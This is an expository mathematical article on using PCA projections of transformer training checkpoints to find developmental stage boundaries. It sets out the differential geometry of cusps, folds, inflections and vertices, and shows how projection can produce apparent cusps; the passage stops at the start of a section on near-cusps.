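# Cusps, folds and turning points in projected training trajectories as markers of developmental stages

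## From training checkpoints to a curve in the plane

A training trajectory is the curve that a neural network's outputs trace as the network learns. To draw one, researchers save copies of the network during training, give every copy the same inputs, and reduce the resulting table of outputs to two or three dimensions. The curves usually bend, some double back, and occasionally one comes to a sharp point. Some researchers interpret these features as boundaries between stages of learning, but others have shown that similar features appear in data with no stages.

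A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of those steps. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A language transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

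Most people monitor a training run by its loss, a single number per step that averages over a huge number of separate predictions. The loss can fall smoothly while the model trades one way of predicting for another. Parameters are also hard to interpret because, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, networks that compute the same function can have very different parameters. Recording the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs avoids both problems but produces thousands of numbers per checkpoint.

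### The output vector and its projection

At each checkpoint, the network receives the same n inputs and outputs m numbers for each. Listing all these numbers in a fixed order gives the output vector aᵢ for the i-th checkpoint, which is a point in a space of s = mn dimensions. As i runs from 1 to T, this point traces a path called the trajectory.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded one logit per token, so the dimension s was 10,000. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. For this one, they fed in 1,024 sequences and recorded 80 output numbers for each, so s was 81,920. Each run provided 5,000 evenly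 spaced checkpoints.

The T output vectors, placed side by side as columns, form a matrix A with s rows and T columns. Nobody can look at a curve in 10,000 dimensions, so the next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the points spread out most.

First compute the mean output vector ā = (a₁ + … + a_T)/T and subtract it from every column. This is centring. Then form the covariance matrix

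C = (1/T) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ.

For any direction u of length one, the number uᵀCu is the variance of the trajectory's coordinate along u. The first principal component u₁ is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. The second, u₂, does the same among all directions perpendicular to u₁, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. The PC score of the i-th checkpoint on component k is

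yₖ(i) = uₖᵀ(aᵢ − ā),

the trajectory's coordinate along uₖ. The explained variance of component k is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the first three components explain 56, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. That is a lot for three directions out of 10,000, but plots of these components still miss the other 22 per cent. Components are ranked by variance, so a change that matters a great deal for the model's behaviour can appear far down the list if it moves few logits or moves them only slightly.

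Centring looks like housekeeping, and once the directions are fixed it is, since subtracting the mean only slides the whole curve sideways without touching its bends. What centring does affect is the choice of directions. The reason is short (own derivation). Write each aᵢ as ā + (aᵢ − ā) and multiply out:

Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ + T āāᵀ.

The cross terms vanish because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Without centring, the last term remains and pulls the first component towards the average output vector, which has nothing to do with how the outputs changed. Suppose there are two outputs and three checkpoints, with output vectors (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 2). Only the second output changes, and with centring, PCA puts all the variance on it. Without centring, the matrix has rows (300, 30) and (30, 5), with eigenvalues of about 303 and 2 and a leading direction of roughly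 (1, 0.1). Over 99 per cent of the "explained variance" then lies along a direction made up almost entirely of the first output, which never changed.

Hoogland and colleagues call their matrix AAᵀ the sample covariance matrix. This is correct (up to a constant factor) only if the mean has already been subtracted from the columns of A. Common PCA software subtracts it automatically, so this may well be a matter of notation, but anyone who repeats the calculation by hand needs to subtract it first.

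A single score can be plotted against training time, or two scores can be plotted against each other, say y₁ across and y₂ up, with the dots joined in order. The second plot gives the curve in the plane. It shows time only through the order of the dots and the gaps between them, which are wide where the outputs change quickly and narrow where they change slowly. The sign of each component is arbitrary, because if u is an eigenvector then so is −u. Flipping the sign mirrors the plot and turns peaks in the score into troughs, so the direction of a turn means nothing by itself, though its presence and timing might be meaningful.

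### Stages and their boundaries

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the companion post to the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, defines a stage as a period whose patterns of change, organisation and functionality differ in kind from those of other periods. A stage boundary is a training time at which one kind of change ends and another begins. The post uses "milestone" for much the same thing, but the term also implies that some structure or behaviour has just finished forming.

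The small language model, for example, was trained for 50,000 steps. In the first 900, it learned bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which, regardless of anything earlier in the text. This is the easiest improvement to make, since a table of token pairs is enough. Between about steps 8,500 and 17,000, it learned to copy repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model raises the probability of B when A appears again. A table of pairs cannot do this, because the rule has to work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Copying requires two of the transformer's attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) working in sequence, one in an earlier layer and the other, called the induction head, in a later layer.

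This change improves some predictions and worsens others within a short window of training. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book as their models acquired induction heads. The models got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared in the passage. They got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always come before "Dursley" and the models now predicted "Dursley" again. The output vector therefore moves in a new direction, and one might hope to find this moment as a corner in the curve.

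Still, where a boundary falls depends on what you measure. In the language model, the heads that later became induction heads began to work together near the start of the second stage, soon after step 900. Hoogland and colleagues found that this happened well before any measurable change in the outputs. A trajectory built from outputs cannot show such a change until it affects the outputs.

### Where the reading came from

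Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether induction heads account for in-context learning, the tendency of language models to predict better the more text they have read. They recorded the loss on each of 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint and ran PCA on the results for several models together. In every model with more than one layer, the resulting curve "abruptly pivots" in the same window in which induction heads form and in-context learning improves. The one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, shows no such pivot. This contrast suggests that the pivot is related to induction heads, but the team judged the pivot by eye and presented it as one of several changes that happen at the same time. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model (against 200 for each small one), which is too few to tell a true corner from a tight bend.

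Their curve was computed from losses rather than outputs. The loss on a token depends on the logits only through the probabilities they produce, and adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change those probabilities. A logit can therefore change while the loss stays the same, so trajectories of losses and outputs need not bend in the same places.

In February 2024 Hoogland and colleagues turned the observation into a method. They applied PCA to the outputs themselves, smoothed the scores, and plotted each pair of the top three components. They then looked for certain geometric features in these plots, giving weight only to those that agree across all the pairs. They took the name "essential dynamics" from molecular dynamics, where Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen had published "Essential dynamics of proteins" in 1993. A simulated protein has thousands of atomic coordinates that change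 over time, and PCA picks out the few collective motions that account for most of the movement. For a neural network, essential dynamics is the study of its training trajectory through the geometry of the projection to the leading components.

### Two meanings of "cusp"

The word "cusp" causes trouble in this literature because it has two meanings, and both are in the background of the method.

A cusp is a sharp point on a curve. In the standard example, the curve (t², t³), the moving point slows to a stop at t = 0 and then sets off in the opposite direction.

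The second is the cusp catastrophe, which belongs to the work of the mathematician René Thom. Here the subject is a system that settles wherever some potential has a minimum, like a ball in a valley, while two outside controls a and b reshape the ground. The standard potential is

V(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

The equilibria are where the slope is zero, so x³ + ax + b = 0. Equilibria merge where the second derivative, 3x² + a, is also zero. This gives a = −3x², and substituting this into the first equation gives b = 2x³ (own derivation). As x varies, the point (−3x², 2x³) traces a curve in the plane of the two controls. There are three equilibria on one side of the curve and one on the other. Two of the three merge on the curve, except at the origin, where all three merge.

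That boundary curve is a cusp in the first sense, the standard (t², t³) with its axes rescaled, and it gives the cusp catastrophe its name. Its axes are the controls of a potential, whereas the axes of a PCA plot are two scores, and the curve in the plot is the path of one system through time. A sharp point in a PCA plot is therefore not evidence that any equilibria merged.

Essential dynamics is concerned with cusps of the first kind. Its motivation comes from Thom and the biologist C. H. Waddington. In 1957, Waddington pictured a developing cell as descending through a landscape towards its final form. Thom connected the milestones of that landscape with singularities, which are special points in the geometry of a potential. If a neural network developed in the same way, with the loss as its landscape, each stage boundary would lie near a point where the slope of the loss is zero. Training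 would nearly halt there, and the loss would go flat for a while.

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues report no clear plateaus in the test loss, and the companion post adds that the gradients never come close to vanishing. Their working hypothesis is the weaker one that, at a boundary, parts of the model may be at a critical point for parts of the data while the rest keeps learning. They acknowledge that the theoretical justification is unclear, so the case for the method depends on whether its boundaries match changes measurable by other means.

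One of those other means, the local learning coefficient λ, also comes from the landscape picture. It measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. A low λ means the parameters can vary in many ways with almost no effect on the loss, so the model is effectively simpler than its parameter count suggests.

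Hoogland and colleagues estimate this coefficient at checkpoints throughout training and put their stage boundaries where its curve levels off. They then use the bends in the trajectory as supporting evidence for those boundaries. In a later version of the work, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide training by the coefficient alone, and their stated method does not include essential dynamics. The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. But calculating the coefficient does not involve PCA, so PCA's artifacts cannot affect it.

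According to the companion post, a cusp may be an artifact of the projection and carry no information about development, and a random walk, which has no developmental stages, produces curves of a similar shape. So when a trajectory turns at, say, step 7,000, the model may have started to learn something different there, or the curve might have turned anyway.

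## Turning points, cusps and vertices of a plane curve

A trajectory plotted in the plane can turn in several ways. One of its two scores can reverse direction, the curve can switch from bending left to bending right, it can come to a sharp point, or it can reach its tightest bend. These are easy to confuse by eye, but the difference matters because rotating or stretching the plot moves some of them to a different checkpoint but not others.

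We write the curve as γ(t) = (x(t), y(t)), where t is training time and x and y are two PC scores. Then γ′ = (x′, y′) is the velocity and γ″ is the acceleration. A real trajectory is a sequence of separate points, but the definitions require a smooth curve (one with derivatives of every order), so we assume for now that such a curve has been drawn through the points.

### Folds and inflections

A fold is a time t₀ at which one coordinate reverses direction. For x, the condition is

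x′(t₀) = 0 and x″(t₀) ≠ 0.

The standard example is x = t², which falls until t = 0 and rises afterwards. The condition on x″ rules out functions like t³, which stops at t = 0 and then continues in the same direction. Nakatsuyama and Takahashi (2024), in *On vertices of frontals in the Euclidean plane*, state the general rule for a function that is zero at t₀. If its first k derivatives vanish there and the next one does not, a smooth change of the time variable turns it into t^(k+1) or −t^(k+1). A fold is the case k = 1, so every fold becomes t² or −t² after subtracting a constant and changing the time variable.

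A plane curve is often smooth where one of its coordinates folds. The curve (t², t), for example, is a parabola lying on its side. Its x coordinate folds at t = 0 only because the curve is vertical there, and the curve is as smooth at that point as anywhere else.

An inflection is a point where the curve switches from bending one way to bending the other, as (t, t³) does at t = 0. For two vectors a and b in the plane, let det(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which is zero when they are parallel. At an inflection the velocity is not zero and

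det(γ′, γ″) = x′y″ − y′x″ = 0.

This determinant is positive where the curve bends left and negative where it bends right. Bruce, Fernandes and Tari (2024), in *On geometric invariants of singular plane curves*, define an inflection as a point where the tangent line has at least 3-point contact with the curve. Normally the contact is 2-point, meaning that the line and the curve match in position and direction. By this definition (t, t⁴) has an inflection at t = 0, although it bends upwards on both sides. With exactly k-point contact, the bend switches direction when k is odd, as for (t, t³), and keeps its direction when k is even.

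### Cusps

The moving point usually keeps going through folds and inflections, but at a cusp it stops and reverses direction. In the standard example (t², t³), the velocity (2t, 3t²) is zero at t = 0.

Matsushita (2024), in *Classifications of cusps appearing on plane curves*, gives a test for this kind of point that uses only derivatives. A curve has an ordinary cusp at t = 0 exactly when

γ′(0) = 0 and det(γ″(0), γ‴(0)) ≠ 0.

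Here, a curve has an ordinary cusp if smooth, invertible changes of the time variable and of the plane's coordinates turn it into (t², t³). For γ(t) = (t², t³), γ″(0) = (2, 0) and γ‴(0) = (0, 6), so the determinant of these two vectors is 12.

A Taylor expansion shows why the test works (own derivation). If the curve passes through the origin with zero velocity, then near t = 0

γ(t) = γ″(0) t²/2 + γ‴(0) t³/6 + …

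The velocity is roughly t γ″(0), which points along −γ″(0) before the stop and along +γ″(0) after it, so the direction of motion turns by 180 degrees. The t³ term changes sign at the stop, so the curve arrives on one side of the line through γ″(0) and leaves on the other. If the determinant were zero, the two branches could lie on the same side or even coincide. For example, the curve (t², t⁴) runs down half a parabola and then back up the same half.

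A curve can have zero velocity at a point without being sharp there. The curve (t³, t⁶) is the parabola y = x², traced by a point that pauses at the bottom. The curve (t³, t⁴) also stops at t = 0 and then carries on the same way. For t ≠ 0, its velocity (3t², 4t³) points in the direction (3, 4t), which turns smoothly through the horizontal as t passes through 0. Matsushita calls this curve a (3,4)-cusp, since mathematicians often use "cusp" for the whole family (tⁿ, tᵐ), but it is the graph of y = x^(4/3), which has a tangent everywhere and no sharp point.

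A cusp also affects the separate scores (own derivation). The coordinate of the curve along a direction u is u·γ. At an ordinary cusp, its first derivative is zero for every u, and its second derivative, u·γ″, is nonzero unless u is perpendicular to γ″. So nearly every coordinate folds at the same checkpoint. If one score turns at a supposed cusp while the other keeps moving steadily, the curve has no cusp there.

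### Curvature, osculating circles and vertices

Curvature measures how fast a curve changes direction per unit of distance travelled. For a plane curve with nonzero velocity,

κ = (x′y″ − y′x″) / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2).

The numerator is the determinant from the inflection test, and dividing by the cube of the speed makes κ independent of how fast the point moves. The osculating circle, the circle that best fits the curve at a point, has radius 1/|κ| and centre γ + n/κ, where n is the unit vector a quarter turn anticlockwise from the direction of travel. A vertex is a point where κ′ = 0.

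Hoogland and colleagues work through the parabola (t, 1 − t²) in their appendix. Its velocity is (1, −2t) and its acceleration (0, −2), so

κ = −2 / (1 + 4t²)^(3/2).

The curvature is strongest at t = 0, the top of the parabola, where |κ| = 2 and the osculating circle has radius 1/2 and centre (0, 1/2). The squared distance from that centre to the curve is

t² + (1/2 − t²)² = 1/4 + t⁴.

The t² terms cancel, so the distance from the centre hardly changes near the top of the parabola, and the curve stays close to the circle there. The appendix gives the centre as (0, 1), but this is a misprint, since (0, 1) is the top of the parabola.

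Order of contact makes "behaves like the circle" exact. Take a point Q and let F(t) = |γ(t) − Q|² be the squared distance. The order of contact at t₀ with the circle around Q that passes through γ(t₀) is the number of successive derivatives of F(t) − F(t₀), counting from the zeroth, that vanish at t₀. For the parabola, F(t) − F(0) = t⁴. The zeroth, first, second and third derivatives vanish and the fourth does not, so the order is 4. A different centre (0, q) gives

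F(t) = (1 − q)² + (2q − 1)t² + t⁴,

and the order is only 2 unless q = 1/2 (own derivation).

Order 4 is special because a circle doesn't have enough freedom to achieve it everywhere. To see this, measure progress along the curve by distance travelled instead of time (own derivation). The velocity is then a unit vector T, and T′ = κn while n′ = −κT. Differentiating F gives

F′ = 2(γ − Q)·T and F″ = 2 + 2κ(γ − Q)·n.

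Setting F′ = 0 puts Q on the line through the point perpendicular to the curve. Setting F″ = 0 fixes its place on that line, at Q = γ + n/κ. That uses up all the choices, and with this Q the third derivative works out as

F‴ = −2κ′/κ.

So wherever κ is not zero, the osculating circle has contact of order at least 3 with the curve, and it reaches order 4 only at a vertex, where κ′ = 0. At an ordinary point, F − F(t₀) changes sign at t₀, as t³ does at 0, so the curve crosses the osculating circle. At a vertex with contact of order exactly 4, the curve stays on one side of the circle near the point of contact.

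Authors count contact at a vertex differently, but they all mean the same point. Bruce and colleagues use 4-point contact, and Hoogland and colleagues use order 4. *Conformal arc-length as ½ dimensional length of the set of osculating circles* (2008) defines a vertex by third-order contact, and Nakatsuyama and Takahashi count the same way.

The evolute is the curve traced by the centres of the osculating circles, e = γ + n/κ. Differentiating it by distance gives (own derivation)

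e′ = T + (1/κ)(−κT) + (1/κ)′n = −(κ′/κ²)n.

The two T terms cancel, leaving e′ = gn with g = −κ′/κ², so the evolute has zero velocity exactly where κ′ = 0. At such a vertex, e″ = g′n and e‴ = g″n − 2κg′T, and their determinant is 2κ(g′)². This is nonzero if κ and κ″ are both nonzero, and in that case the evolute has an ordinary cusp by Matsushita's test. Bruce and colleagues state the same result for every simple vertex (one with contact of order exactly 4) that is not an inflection.

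For the parabola, the formula for the centre gives (own derivation)

e(t) = (−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²),

which is the standard cusp turned on its side and rescaled, with its tip at (0, 1/2). The tip points up at the parabola. According to *Equilibria of plane convex bodies* (2019), on a smooth closed convex curve the tip points towards the curve where the radius of curvature has a local minimum and away from it where the radius has a local maximum. So a vertex can mark the flattest part of a stretch of curve as well as its tightest bend. Anyone looking for turns in a trajectory presumably wants only the tight ones, and the direction of the tip separates the two.

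Hoogland and colleagues search for vertices by drawing osculating circles along the projected trajectory and looking for "accentuated" ones, where many nearby points share nearly the same circle. For a more systematic check, they look for cusps in the evolute, citing the textbook *Curves and Singularities* by Bruce and Giblin. By the formula for e′, the centre moves by |κ′|/κ² per unit of distance travelled, and the radius 1/|κ| changes by the same amount. Both rates are zero at a vertex, so nearby circles almost coincide there and their outlines merge into a dark ring.

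The effect is large even for a parabola (own derivation). Between t = 0 and t = 0.1 the centre moves 0.03, from (0, 0.5) to (−0.004, 0.47). Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6 it moves about 0.49, from (−0.5, −0.25) to (−0.864, −0.58).

But the circles also crowd together wherever training changes the outputs slowly, even where there is no vertex. This is because, with one circle drawn per checkpoint, the centre moves from one circle to the next by roughly |κ′|/κ² times the distance the trajectory covers between checkpoints. The evolute is better evidence of a vertex, since slow movement along the curve does not give it a cusp.

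Vertices are also common. The four-vertex theorem, which Nakatsuyama and Takahashi recall, guarantees at least four on any smooth closed curve that has no cusps and doesn't cross itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a training trajectory, because the trajectory doesn't return to its start, and a curve that isn't closed may have no vertices, as with a steadily tightening spiral. But any curve that bends more and then less has a vertex, so finding a single one is not very surprising.

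### What survives a change of view

PCA computes the directions of the plot's axes from the data, and whoever makes the plot chooses their scales. These directions and scales affect turning points, cusps and vertices differently.

| Feature | Rotating the plot | Stretching one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Fold in one score | usually moves to another checkpoint | stays |
| Inflection | stays | stays |
| Cusp | stays | stays |
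| Vertex | stays | usually moves to another checkpoint |

Invertible linear maps of the plane preserve cusps and inflections, because the tests for both depend only on whether certain vectors and determinants are zero. Such a map M replaces γ′ by Mγ′, and likewise for the higher derivatives. A zero velocity therefore stays zero, and every determinant is multiplied by det M, which is not zero. Matsushita proves that cusps also survive smooth curved changes of coordinates. Such a change can remove an inflection, as when (x, y) → (x, y − x³) turns the curve (t, t³) into a straight line.

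The location of a fold depends on the axis. The height of the parabola (t, 1 − t²) folds at t = 0. If the axis is tilted by an angle θ, the new height is (1 − t²) cos θ + t sin θ, which folds at t = (tan θ)/2 (own derivation). A tilt of 10 degrees moves the fold to t ≈ 0.09, and a tilt of 45 degrees moves it to t = 0.5. More generally, at any point with nonzero velocity and nonzero curvature, the coordinate perpendicular to the velocity has a fold, so every such point is a turning point for some axis. A PC score shows only the turning points for its own axis. Stretching that axis multiplies the score by a constant, which doesn't change when the score reverses.

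Vertices have the opposite weakness. Bruce and colleagues note that similarities preserve vertices. Similarities are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, and they take circles to circles. Stretching one axis turns circles into ellipses, so it doesn't generally preserve vertices, which are defined using circles.

The ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) shows how badly it fails. It has four vertices, at t = 0, π/2, π and 3π/2. The general formula of Nakatsuyama and Takahashi gives its evolute as (1.5 cos³ t, −3 sin³ t), a four-pointed star. The curvature is 2 at the ends of the long axis and 1/4 at the ends of the short one. Halving the horizontal scale turns the ellipse into a circle. The evolute shrinks to a single point, and because the curvature is now constant, nothing distinguishes the four former vertices from the rest of the curve. Compressing the curve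 further in the same direction brings back four isolated vertices at the same values of t, but the points that were flattest are now the most sharply curved.

In less symmetrical cases, rescaling one axis moves a vertex along the curve (own derivation). The curve (t − t², t + t²) is a tilted parabola. Its determinant x′y″ − y′x″ is constant, so its curvature peaks where its speed is lowest. The squared speed is (1 − 2t)² + (1 + 2t)² = 2 + 8t², so the vertex is at t = 0. If we double the horizontal scale, the determinant is still constant along the curve, but the squared speed becomes 5 − 12t + 20t², which is lowest at t = 0.3. The vertex therefore moves to a later checkpoint even though the training run is the same.

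Standardising the scores before computing curvature, which is common in data analysis, can stretch one axis relative to the other by a factor of about two. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the first two components explain 56 and 15 per cent of the variance, so the first score has √(56/15) ≈ 1.9 times the standard deviation of the second. One reason to leave the scores unscaled is that distances in the plane are then projections of real distances between output vectors. But those distances depend on which outputs the vectors include and in what units.

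Relabelling time changes less. Suppose t = φ(s) for some smooth φ whose derivative is never zero, such as the change from training steps to their logarithm (leaving out step 0). The curve in the plane passes through the same points, so its cusps, inflections and vertices stay in the same places. In a plot of one score against time, a fold moves along the time axis but stays at the same checkpoint. This is because the derivative of y(φ(s)) is y′φ′, which is zero exactly when y′ is, and the second derivative at that point is y″(φ′)², which is nonzero because y″ is nonzero at a fold.

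Other features of a score plot, such as inflections, are less robust to a change of time axis. A score that decays like e^(−t) has no inflection when plotted against t. Plotted against s = log t, it becomes exp(−e^s), whose second derivative, (e^(2s) − e^s) exp(−e^s), changes sign at s = 0 (own derivation). On a logarithmic axis, the steadily decaying score therefore appears to drop fastest at t = 1.

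### The definition of a cusp in Lemma B.3

Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define a cusp differently from Matsushita, saying that a projected curve has a cusp singularity at t₀ if γ′(t₀) = γ″(t₀) = 0. Lemma B.3 in the appendix is meant to justify this by showing that a cusp is a limiting case of a vertex, where the osculating circle has radius zero. In the lemma, a plane curve has contact of order 4 with the squared distance from its own point γ(t₀) if and only if γ′ and γ″ both vanish at t₀.

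By the paper's own definition of contact, this is wrong (own derivation). Put Q = γ(t₀) and F(t) = |γ(t) − Q|². At t₀ the difference γ − Q is zero, so F = 0 and F′ = 0 for any curve at all. The next two derivatives there are

F″ = 2|γ′|² and F‴ = 6 γ′·γ″.

F″ and F‴ both vanish when γ′ = 0, and F″ is nonzero otherwise. So the order of contact is at least 4 exactly when γ′ = 0, whatever the value of γ″. In that case the fourth derivative of F is 6|γ″|², so the order is exactly 4 when γ″ ≠ 0. If γ″ = 0 as well, the fifth derivative also vanishes and the order is at least 6.

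This holds for the standard curves. For (t², t³) the squared distance from the origin is t⁴ + t⁶, which has order 4. For (t³, t⁴) it is t⁶ + t⁸, which has order 6. Both values agree with a general theorem from Bruce and colleagues, which states that a curve beginning with tᵐ has contact 2m with the zero-radius circle at the origin.

The printed proof contains an indexing error. It rewrites the condition for order k in terms of the zeroth to (k − 2)th derivatives of (γ − Q)·γ′. For k = 4 these are the zeroth, first and second derivatives, but the proof writes out the first, second and third. The third derivative belongs to the condition for order 5 and contains the term 3|γ″|², which forces γ″ = 0.

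As a result, the definition excludes the ordinary cusp (t², t³), where γ″(0) = (2, 0), and admits (t³, t⁴), which never reverses. A program that searched for γ′ = γ″ = 0 would miss the ordinary cusps it was supposed to find. The published plots are probably unaffected, because Hoogland and colleagues say that in practice they look for sharp points where the tangent direction jumps, which include ordinary cusps. The later steps of their argument are also unaffected, because those steps need only contact of order at least 4, which γ′ = 0 already provides.

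The idea behind the lemma also survives the correction. Take the curve (t², t³ + εt) for a small positive number ε (own derivation). Its velocity at t = 0 is (0, ε), so it no longer stops, and

x′y″ − y′x″ = 2t·6t − 2(3t² + ε) = 6t² − 2ε.

At t = 0 the curvature is −2ε/ε³ = −2/ε², and because κ takes the same value at t and −t, this point is a vertex. Its osculating circle has radius ε²/2. As ε goes to zero, the circle shrinks to a point and the vertex becomes a cusp. The curvature formula also gives inflections at t = ±√(ε/3), which merge into the cusp too. Bruce and colleagues count two inflections and three vertices concentrated in every ordinary cusp. If ε is small and negative, the curve makes a tiny loop instead. At ε = 0.1 the circle's radius is only 0.005, so on a plot a few units across, the smooth bend would look like a sharp point.

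## What projection can create and what it cannot

A cusp in a plot of two PC scores has two possible explanations. The trajectory may have stopped for a moment, with none of the outputs changing. Or it may have kept moving, but perpendicular to the plane of the plot, where the motion doesn't show. A car driving directly towards a camera looks stationary for the same reason.

The plot can't tell these two cases apart, but the rest of the output vector can.

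### Why almost no view has a cusp

Take a smooth curve γ(t) in three dimensions that never stops and never crosses itself. Choose a unit vector v as the line of sight, and project the curve onto the plane perpendicular to v. The projection removes the part of every vector that lies along v, so the visible velocity is

γ′ − (γ′·v)v.

This is zero exactly when γ′ is parallel to v. Dias and Nuño-Ballesteros, in *Plane curve diagrams and geometrical applications*, state the classical result that a generic projection of such a curve has no cusps. Its only special points are those where two stretches of the curve cross at an angle.

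Projection can create crossings but usually not cusps, as counting equations and unknowns shows (own derivation). A cusp needs both components of the visible velocity to be zero at the same t. That gives two equations in one unknown, which usually have no solution. A crossing needs x(t) = x(s) and y(t) = y(s), which gives two equations in two unknowns, so crossings can occur and a small change of view doesn't remove them. If the viewpoint moves along a path, its position on the path is a second unknown for the cusp, so cusps can appear during the movement, but only at isolated moments.

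Each line of sight v is a point on the unit sphere, and the curve's direction of travel traces a path on that sphere as t runs. A cusp appears only when v or −v lies on this path. The path has no area, so a randomly chosen v misses it, although a moving v can cross it. For an observer at a finite distance, the viewpoints fill three-dimensional space, and Wall (2010), in *Generic space curves, geometry and numerology*, classifies them by the singularity they show. One class is the surface swept out by the curve's tangent lines, which again has one dimension fewer than the space of viewpoints.

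Output vectors have thousands of dimensions instead of three, but a cusp in the plot still needs two equations to hold at one t. This is because the visible velocity is (u₁·γ′, u₂·γ′), where u₁ and u₂ are the axes of the plot. John Mather proved a much more general theorem in 1973, which *Generic linear perturbations* (Ichiki, 2016) restates for linear projections between spaces of any dimension. For almost all of these projections, singularities occur only as often as this kind of counting allows.

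In a three-dimensional plot of three scores, a cusp requires all three scores to have zero derivative at the same t, and even crossings are absent from almost every view. For projections like these, *A transversality theorem for multiple-point crossings under generic linear perturbations* (Ichiki, 2025) also bounds the dimension of the set of exceptions. A sharp point is therefore harder to explain as an accident of the view in a three-dimensional plot than in a flat one.

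By a theorem of David, which Dias and Nuño-Ballesteros restate, a generic space curve shows only ten types of local picture when viewed from any direction. One is a smooth curve, seven involve two or more stretches of the curve meeting at a point, and two are sharp points that a single stretch can produce alone. These two are the ordinary cusp and the ramphoid cusp, whose branches leave on the same side of their shared tangent, as in (t², t⁴ + t⁵). Torsion is the rate at which a space curve twists out of the plane in which it is bending. A view along the tangent gives an ordinary cusp if the torsion there is nonzero and a ramphoid cusp if it is zero.

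Torsion also affects how wide the cusp looks. *Capturing information on curves and surfaces from their projected images* (2019) describes a number called the cuspidal curvature,

μ = det(γ″, γ‴) / |γ″|^(5/2),

where γ is the plane curve and the derivatives are taken at the cusp. At a small distance d from the tip, the gap between the branches is about 0.94 |μ| d^(3/2) (own derivation, from the Taylor expansion). For a space curve viewed along its tangent, *Geometric invariants of $5/2$-cuspidal edges* (2017) gives this number as τ/√κ, where τ is the torsion and κ the curvature in space. The width of such a cusp therefore depends on how the trajectory bends and twists, and has nothing to do with whether training slowed down.

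### Two curves with the same picture

The curves (t², t³, t) and (t², t³, t⁴) look identical when viewed along the third axis. Both give (t², t³), the standard cusp.

The first curve has velocity (2t, 3t², 1). Its squared speed is 4t² + 9t⁴ + 1, which is at least 1, so it never stops. At t = 0 it moves along the third axis at speed 1. No two values of t give parallel velocities, so each view can show at most one cusp. *Rational Cuspidal Curves* (2015) proves the corresponding fact for observers at a finite distance from this curve, the twisted cubic.

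The second curve does stop at t = 0, where its velocity (2t, 3t², 4t³) is zero, so its projection also stops there in every view. Just after the stop, the curve moves back the way it came, along γ″ = (2, 0, 0), so the projection reverses in every view except the one along the first axis (own derivation). The determinant in Matsushita's test is 12v₃ up to sign, where v₃ is the third component of the viewing direction v. This is nonzero for almost every v, so almost every view shows an ordinary cusp.

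A full stop is a much stronger condition than a cusp in one plot. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, all 10,000 components of the velocity must be zero at the same t, so a full stop needs an explanation, such as training passing very close to a point where the gradient vanishes. Hoogland and colleagues report seeing singularities in some of the flat projections but none in the trajectory itself, which they draw in the space of the leading components. Their sharp points therefore resemble the first curve more than the second.

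A cusp created by projection can still be informative. If the plot of the first two scores has a cusp while the trajectory keeps moving, both scores have momentarily stopped changing and all the change is in the other components. The cusp depends on the choice of axes as well as on the training run, so slightly different axes would turn it into another shape.

### Tilting the view through a cusp

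*Looking at bent wires* (Mond, 1995) describes viewing a knotted wire with one eye. Crossings persist when the eye moves slightly, but every other singularity is unstable and can break up. What it turns into depends on the direction in which the eye moves.

The curve (t², t³, t) shows this when ε times its third coordinate is added to its second. The plot becomes the earlier family (t², t³ + εt), so the smooth bend, cusp and loop are all views of one space curve. Apart from a slight rescaling of one axis, they are what an observer sees after tilting the line of sight by arctan ε. When ε is negative, the loop closes at t = ±√(−ε), at distance |ε| from the turn (own derivation). Its height, the gap between the two extremes of t³ + εt, is about 0.77 |ε|^(3/2). The radius of curvature at t = 0 is ε²/2 for tilts in either direction.

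| ε | Tilt | Picture near t = 0 | Radius at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | smooth bend | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 6° | smooth bend that looks sharp | 0.005 |
| 0 | none | cusp | 0 |
| −0.1 | 6° the other way | loop 0.1 long and 0.024 high | 0.005 |
| −0.5 | 27° the other way | loop 0.5 long and 0.27 high | 0.125 |

In *Projections of space curves and duality*, Oset Sinha and Tari (2011) find the same sequence at the ordinary cusps of every generic space curve. As the line of sight passes through the tangent direction, one crossing disappears and two inflections appear.

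Tilting the other axis has a much weaker effect (own derivation). Adding η times the third coordinate to the first gives (t² + ηt, t³). Substitute t = s − η/2, shift the origin, and add 3η/2 times the first coordinate to the second. The result is

(s², s³ + (3η²/4)s),

the same family with ε = 3η²/4. At η = 0.1, ε is only 0.0075. It is also never negative, so this tilt produces no loop in either direction. Someone who happened to tilt only this axis could easily conclude that the cusp was stable.

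### Near-cusps are common

Exact cusps may be rare, but a tight bend can look like one, so a better question is how often the speed of the projected trajectory becomes very small.

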